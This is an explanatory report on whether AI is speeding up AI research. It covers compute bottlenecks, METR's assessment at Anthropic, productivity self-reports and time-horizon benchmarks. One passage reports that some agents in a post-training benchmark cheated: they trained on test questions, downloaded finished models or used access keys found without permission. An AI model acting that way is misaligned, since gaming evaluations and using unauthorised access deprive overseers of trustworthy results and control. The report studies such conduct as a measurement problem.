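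The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for initial training by 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, so many improvements barely show up in small tests. Companies may have found such improvements because they expected to have more chips every year and were looking for them. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different improvements, as university laboratories already do. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and checking whether the methods that do best in small runs also do best in large ones. A full test would need a frontier training run, which very few organisations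 can afford.

How far better software can ease the compute shortage also depends on whether experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of automated researchers and the number of useful experiments, total research effort doubles whatever σ is, and r alone again determines the outcome. But if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, better software doesn't ease the shortage, because companies will use it to train a better model on the same chips, and a near-frontier experiment will need as much compute as before.

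Showing that research labour and compute are complements (σ below 1) is not enough to rule out a large speed-up, because they may be only weak complements. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a standard formula with σ at about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Two years of progress would then take less than a month, at least until ideas got harder to find. With equal weight on labour and compute, a σ of 0.5 lowers the maximum to twice the current pace, and a σ of zero allows no speed-up.

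Chan and colleagues suggest imagining automation in reverse. They reason that with a tenth as many researchers, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so multiplying the workforce might speed it up a lot. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because other limits can keep extra workers from helping. A restaurant kitchen with one oven suffers badly if nine of its ten cooks leave, but it gains little from hiring ninety more.

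### Data, long training runs and parallel work

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly worked around this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research well because an agent can change training code and soon see whether the change helped. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive experiment. A data shortage might therefore limit AI's ability to improve AI less than it limits the spread of those gains to other fields, which would lower the probability of general intelligence given automated research.

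Training data also complicate the estimates of r. Some researchers think that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Companies can probably gain only once from filtering the internet more carefully, and Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could lower their confidence in a software-driven explosion. But AI might help produce the more elaborate training material that companies now use after initial training.

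Training time also limits the pace of progress. A large run can take three months or more. At ten times the current pace, thirty months of progress at today's rate would have to happen during a single three-month run. That is possible only if runs get much shorter or most of the gains come from improving existing models. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but have no direct evidence of how much either could help. If neither helps much, each round of improvement will take at least as long as a training run, and Ord regards such a minimum time per round as the main obstacle to runaway growth.

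Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. There is no record of a research team that large. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers, rather than the difficulty of dividing up their work, has usually held technology back. If so, past data can't show at what size adding researchers to a team stops helping, because no team has reached that size.

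Trammell's point that some work must be done in sequence also applies to AI experiments. Extra chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Copies of an AI system may coordinate much more easily than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of education. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together, though the number would still be finite.

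### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues bring these pieces together by asking how much one more step in AI ability adds to research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In their calculation, progress can accelerate without more chips or people if:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). The calculation uses r = 1, because both research effort and software efficiency have roughly tripled each year. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires each ECI point to add at least 15% to research effort. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

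Nobody has measured u directly, but Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough check. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no proven benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points is 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that u is rising, so an average over the whole period may understate what the newest models add.

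Uncertainty in r alone is enough to reverse this result. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8% and the 9% figure just passes it. The fourfold gain is too doubtful for this to show that an explosion has begun.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam starts from Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on their figures. If r and the 6.5 stay the same, Naam's conclusion would mean that those 16 points raised research productivity by roughly 30% to 60%, not fourfold. The disagreement is largely about how much AI helps researchers today.

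Naam also argues that progress shows no runaway acceleration and that each further gain takes exponentially more resources. A METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, gives some support for diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and their returns shrank much faster than those of human contributors. Still, the pace of progress in Anthropic's models has nearly doubled since October 2025, so Naam's claim about acceleration holds only if "runaway" means much more than that.

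One weakness of the argument from exponentially growing resources is that the choice of axes can produce the result. In Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 ECI points. ECI flattens sharply when plotted against compute, so returns seem to collapse, but the same data form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of ECI, and on that scale it rises far faster than compute. An ECI point has no natural size, so the shape of the curve can't show whether self-improvement will stall. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength avoids this problem, because changing the scale of ability changes u and the 6.5 in opposite directions and leaves their product the same. However, the estimate still depends on u, for which there is no good measurement.

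In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe their estimates as very loose and as a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues go a little further and think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has risen that steeply while software has improved at its old rate, r is lower than the estimates from older data. But Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much any company spends on running AI for research, so outsiders can't yet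 correct those estimates.

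## What has been measured inside AI companies

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already helps the people who build it. For years, outsiders could only guess at this. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to assess it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the team's conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

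### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

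The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI system an ability, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. This puts systems on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. An analyst then fits one straight line to the AECI scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

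With the break in October 2025, METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The interval accounts for scatter in the data but not for a poor choice of method. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

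Much of the evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up beyond a single leap comes from recent models it has not released, which raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one leap with Mythos, a class of model it began using internally in early 2026, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

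A jump may still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer dprkay (2026) replotted METR's points and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits them quite well. A jump can come from a single decision, such as training a much larger model, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility for Mythos. But a steeper slope needs a lasting cause, and 1.63 times the earlier slope is still a large increase, so dprkay's fit reduces the acceleration without removing it.

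### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI raised it to 1.9 times.

The public part of the reasoning is mostly by elimination. Training compute is the usual explanation for better models, and METR is confident that it did not grow fast enough to explain the change. Employees also described how AI had changed their work, and one told METR that researchers could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the present pace, not the whole year.

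The rest of METR's reasoning is secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but couldn't describe any of them publicly. Readers therefore can't check how METR got from "not training compute" to "mostly AI", or its finding that no bottleneck is likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Seeing the evidence might not settle these questions, because METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that members of its own team disagreed.

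The most specific objection concerns a different use of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR ruled out growth in *training* compute but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

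If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them about three times as many chips. Software progress then triples, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain and compute for the other 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and extra experiment compute for 36%.

This calculation assumes that the last chip costs no more than the first. In practice, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and from customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Figures from OpenAI suggest that a company can move its chips quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how new security rules in August restricted work on its Astra model. Within a week,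 Astra's share of the chips in one kind of training fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. However, those chips stayed within research, and taking chips from paying customers would be harder.

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because they answer different questions. If Anthropic moved chips into experiments only because AI had made ideas so easy to generate, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too. But a company can't repeat that gain by moving the same chips again, so the 44% is more relevant to whether the loop can continue on fixed hardware.

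### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see its unredacted version.

Overall progress comes from more training compute and better software. Suppose each used to supply one unit a year. For the total to double to four units while compute still supplies one, software has to supply three, which is three times as much as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would need to supply only 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

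Researchers also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of each. Without more compute, doubling software progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

In the last step, Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra therefore raises the figure for today to about ten, but says the true figure could be much higher or lower. A figure of ten means that each researcher does everything ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to divide up the work.

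The table starts from a version of the argument without the last step and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| None: pace doubles, software supplied half of earlier progress, labour and experiments matter equally | 3 | 9 |
| Overall pace rises 1.4 times, as with all developers' models | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| AI causes only 80% of the acceleration | 2.6 | 6.8 |
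| Software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third, experiments two-thirds | 3 | 27 |
| Experiment compute is double its old trend | 3 | 4.5 |
| The faster pace has lasted six months and ideas get harder to find (r = 1) | 3 | 81 |

The last row assumes that software efficiency normally triples every year. After six months of progress at triple speed, efficiency would be three times what it would have been on the old trend, and with r at 1, ideas would be three times as hard to find. Keeping up that pace would then take nine times the usual research effort. If the increase came from labour alone, labour would have to rise to 81 times its usual level. If software progress had only doubled in speed, the labour speed-up required after six months would be 12, close to Cotra's figure.

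Nobody at Anthropic has reported a speed-up near 81. If software progress has tripled, the change must be very recent, experiments must have grown along with labour, or r must be well above 1.

Cotra notes that the estimate of about tenfold is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold. The match is weak support, because one reasonable change to the calculation can move the result to 3 or 81, so it could agree with a wide range of self-reports. The conclusion that researchers have sped up by more than progress as a whole is much safer than the number. It holds as long as training compute and experiments matter at all and neither has sped up as much as researchers have.

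### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the figures that people quote most often. AI wrote over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding also moved the bottleneck to review, because people struggle to check code as fast as Claude writes it.

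Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a newer and more direct measure of research, the share of the company's research and development that AI carries out. The share AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year.

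Five months is a short record for such an extrapolation, and people usually delegate the easiest work first. The share of work delegated also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because researchers also use AI under closer supervision for much of the remaining 74%.

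OpenAI reports a similar shift. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per researcher reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown. People still provided most of the direction. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

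Anthropic tested research judgement more directly by collecting 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking several models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

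### From lines of code to research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the speed-up of the whole job is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8.

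Kwa shows that when researchers produce eight times as much code, their overall speed-up barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers will move their time away from coding, so they can produce that much code only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time they save makes them 2.75 times as fast overall. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their day on it, so a fivefold gain per hour is enough, and they become 2.9 times as fast overall.

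The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median among people he asked. The speed-up is 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

AI may help more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, and under that assumption Kwa's estimates range from 2.3 to 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines. Taking the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimates to about 2. Researchers also now write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code to diagram all the dependencies in a project. If verbosity and code of little value each halved the real increase, M would be 2 and the speed-up only 1.4.

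Kwa's estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate is for spring 2026 and counts only AI's help with coding. He also estimates that a speed-up of about 3.5 would double overall research progress, far less than Cotra's ten. Much of that gap arises because Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula directly to research progress, whereas Cotra first estimates how much faster software must improve to make up for training compute that grows no faster than before, and then accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find.

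### How far to trust self-reports

The reported fourfold gain at Anthropic is the median answer from a March 2026 poll, in which 130 research staff compared their output when using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

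People have misjudged such gains before. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Reports of speed can also mislead readers who take them as reports of value. In a METR survey (2026), the median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of participants' work.

These problems weaken the fourfold and twelvefold figures more than they weaken METR's main estimate, which is based on the scores of AI models and doesn't use employees' survey answers.

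### Anthropic's incentives

Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published its code figures days after filing to go public. Nobody had audited the figures. When METR's assessment came out in early November, the company was preparing for what could be the largest share sale ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its products are improving themselves.

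Anthropic's risk reports are hard to explain as simple exaggeration. The company's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold, which Anthropic crosses if capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Crossing it is awkward for a company that says its risks are low. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

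In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

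METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. That report's case that Anthropic's models could not automate research depended heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including the results of its own tests.

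The errors that METR found made AI's contribution look smaller, while the share sale gave Anthropic a reason to make it look larger. An outside evaluator is the obvious remedy, but METR is not completely independent of the companies it studies. It depends on them for access, which it acknowledges it could lose by criticising their redactions. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

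### One fast year or a compounding loop

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, and a year of doubled speed could also be a one-time gain. AI now writes most of the code, a shift that a company can make only once. If coding was half of a researcher's job, making it instant can at most double that researcher's pace, and any further gain has to come from the other half.

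There is some evidence that AI has begun to help there. The share of research done under only light supervision rose quickly, and OpenAI's agents are doing more of every type of research task in the company's records. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute to the most important parts of training a model, although it could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts on its own.

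Cotra's point about harder ideas is a better reply. It implies that a fixed amount of help from AI speeds up progress only briefly. Anthropic could keep up a doubled pace for many months only if the help kept growing, or if it put much more compute into experiments. A steady slope of 1.9 would therefore already suggest that the help was growing, even before the slope rose. This argument depends on the evidence that the slope is steady, and if dprkay is right about the jump, some of the year's progress came at once.

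Nobody has yet shown that the slope is rising. Published estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. The last increase does not show compounding, because it came from adding more models to the same comparison with the period before October 2025. To show compounding, researchers would have to divide the time since then into parts and find a steeper slope in the later part, but each part would contain few models.

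The gains may also be narrower than they appear. METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and AI companies can train their models on that kind of task. Anthropic argues that most AI research is work of this kind, in which people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, while ideas that change the field arrive years apart. If so, faster progress on well-specified tasks could keep the self-improvement loop going for some time, even if AI remained poor at setting its own goals. But that progress would be much weaker evidence that AI can do most other jobs.

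Not all of the forecasters who study this most closely expected the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Another year of data would help them, but the tests are becoming less informative. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its August estimate because its models had begun to max out its most concrete tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research skills of public models are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

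## What tests and experiments show about research ability, general intelligence and superintelligence

It is hard to tell how much of a researcher's job AI can do from a benchmark score or a count of merged code. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

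### The length of task AI can complete

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times the attempts that succeed. AI agents then try each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an analyst fits a curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon. The number k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k = 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks.

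The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

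The latest figures, reported by The Information and cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. Williams puts the average doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At the recent pace, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year and would reach a working year in about 20 months, compared with more than three years at the average pace since 2019.

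The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the best agents could already do nearly everything in METR's tests, and because METR had often estimated, not measured, how long its longest tasks take humans. METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks.

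ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human task times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. When the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the forecast date of any milestone by only about four months.

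Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This made some of the past growth easier to achieve, but today's best systems passed that range long ago.

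A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, a program can usually score them, and the people whose times METR records are new to the project. METR found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with agents' success on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The internal time horizon, meaning the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability, is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolating from the models' benchmark scores gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

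A 12-minute horizon makes the agents look weaker than they are. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible as given, perhaps because of a missing file or a vague request. An agent then has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon of any length. Critics of Naam raised the same issue.

This affects the 50% standard less. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours in real research, less than a tenth of the working week that METR's tests suggest. Naam is therefore right that the gap is large, but its size depends heavily on the reliability a job requires.

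### Tests of AI research itself

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests the first step, automated AI research, more directly by having agents do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours and one H100, a powerful AI chip, to raise a small model's score on a chosen test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained.

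Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they found to generate training data without permission. An AI company that relied on such agents would have to check how they got each result, which would use up some of the time they saved.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer scores for one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They are not comparable with the earlier averages, which cover several models. The table shows how well the model did after each agent had trained it, with Alibaba's own version for comparison:

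| Test (scores in %) | Alibaba's version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Open-ended requests | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Use of software tools | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 16.1 |
| School mathematics | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| Health questions | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 |
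| Short programs | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 58.9 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 30.3 |

The raw model averages 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap to Alibaba's version. The previous model, GPT-5.5, closed 57%. That is fast progress on a real part of AI research, but the results vary widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Alibaba's version at tool use but scored little more than a quarter as much on open-ended requests. Kimi K3 did best of all on health questions but failed completely at tool use. Alibaba's researchers also had to make one model that was good at everything, whereas an agent in this benchmark works on one test at a time.

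Chan and colleagues cite another experiment as a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions than human experts. In *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026) set AI to work on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The problem suits agents well because they can train the strong model, measure its performance and try another idea.

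Agents have more trouble when they have to decide what to measure. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on the research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

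Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. This shows that AI can take a small research project from idea to paper. It is weak evidence about large projects, because workshops accept preliminary work and we can't tell from one accepted paper how often such a system fails.

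### From faster coding to finished products

Tests on isolated tasks leave out the people who have to use the results. METR's randomised trial of early 2025 included sixteen experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. AI slowed the developers down, as the previous section mentioned. The result is now dated because it applies to the tools of early 2025, and it covers people who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add.

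METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study suggesting that newer models make developers materially faster. But METR no longer considers the trial design reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The remaining tasks were the ones where AI helped least, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

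Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. If a developer works on four tasks in parallel and each takes twice as long as before, the developer finishes twice as much work per day, but a trial that times each task will record a slowdown.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) avoided this problem by counting what developers produced. As MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If 2.8 times as much coding leads to 1.3 times as many releases, then β in Kwa's formula from the previous section, U = M^β, is about 0.25, half the weight Kwa gave to coding in AI research. This is only a rough illustration, because 180% is the largest rise the researchers found, not the typical one.

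The gap may be smaller inside an AI company, because internal experiments don't need customers and the company can start using a better training method the day it works. The study therefore gives more reason for caution about how quickly AI will change the economy than about how quickly it will speed up AI research. It still shows that when AI makes an activity easier, output can rise far less than the activity does.

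### Uneven ability and general intelligence

The second step, general intelligence, requires skill at nearly all cognitive work, and AI's recent gains are much narrower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields where developers can train models against automatic checks. A fourth measure, a machine learning test in which models can't use outside tools, showed no similar acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could easily have missed a change.

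The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive result of this kind. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. With a checker this strict, a system can make any number of mistakes as long as its final proof passes. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, also guided the approach until near the end. The result shows that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but not how the same system would do in a field with no checker and no guide.

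In the same month, METR published results for tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI is improving at this kind of work too, from a much lower level. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

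Checkability only partly explains the uneven results. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Programs can test much of that code, so the failures probably have more to do with the system's size and how many of its parts a change can affect. Chan and colleagues likewise report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

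Skill at AI research may carry over to other fields, and work by METR offers some support for this. METR analysed nine benchmarks in areas including scientific reasoning, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found that time horizons were growing at similar rates but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

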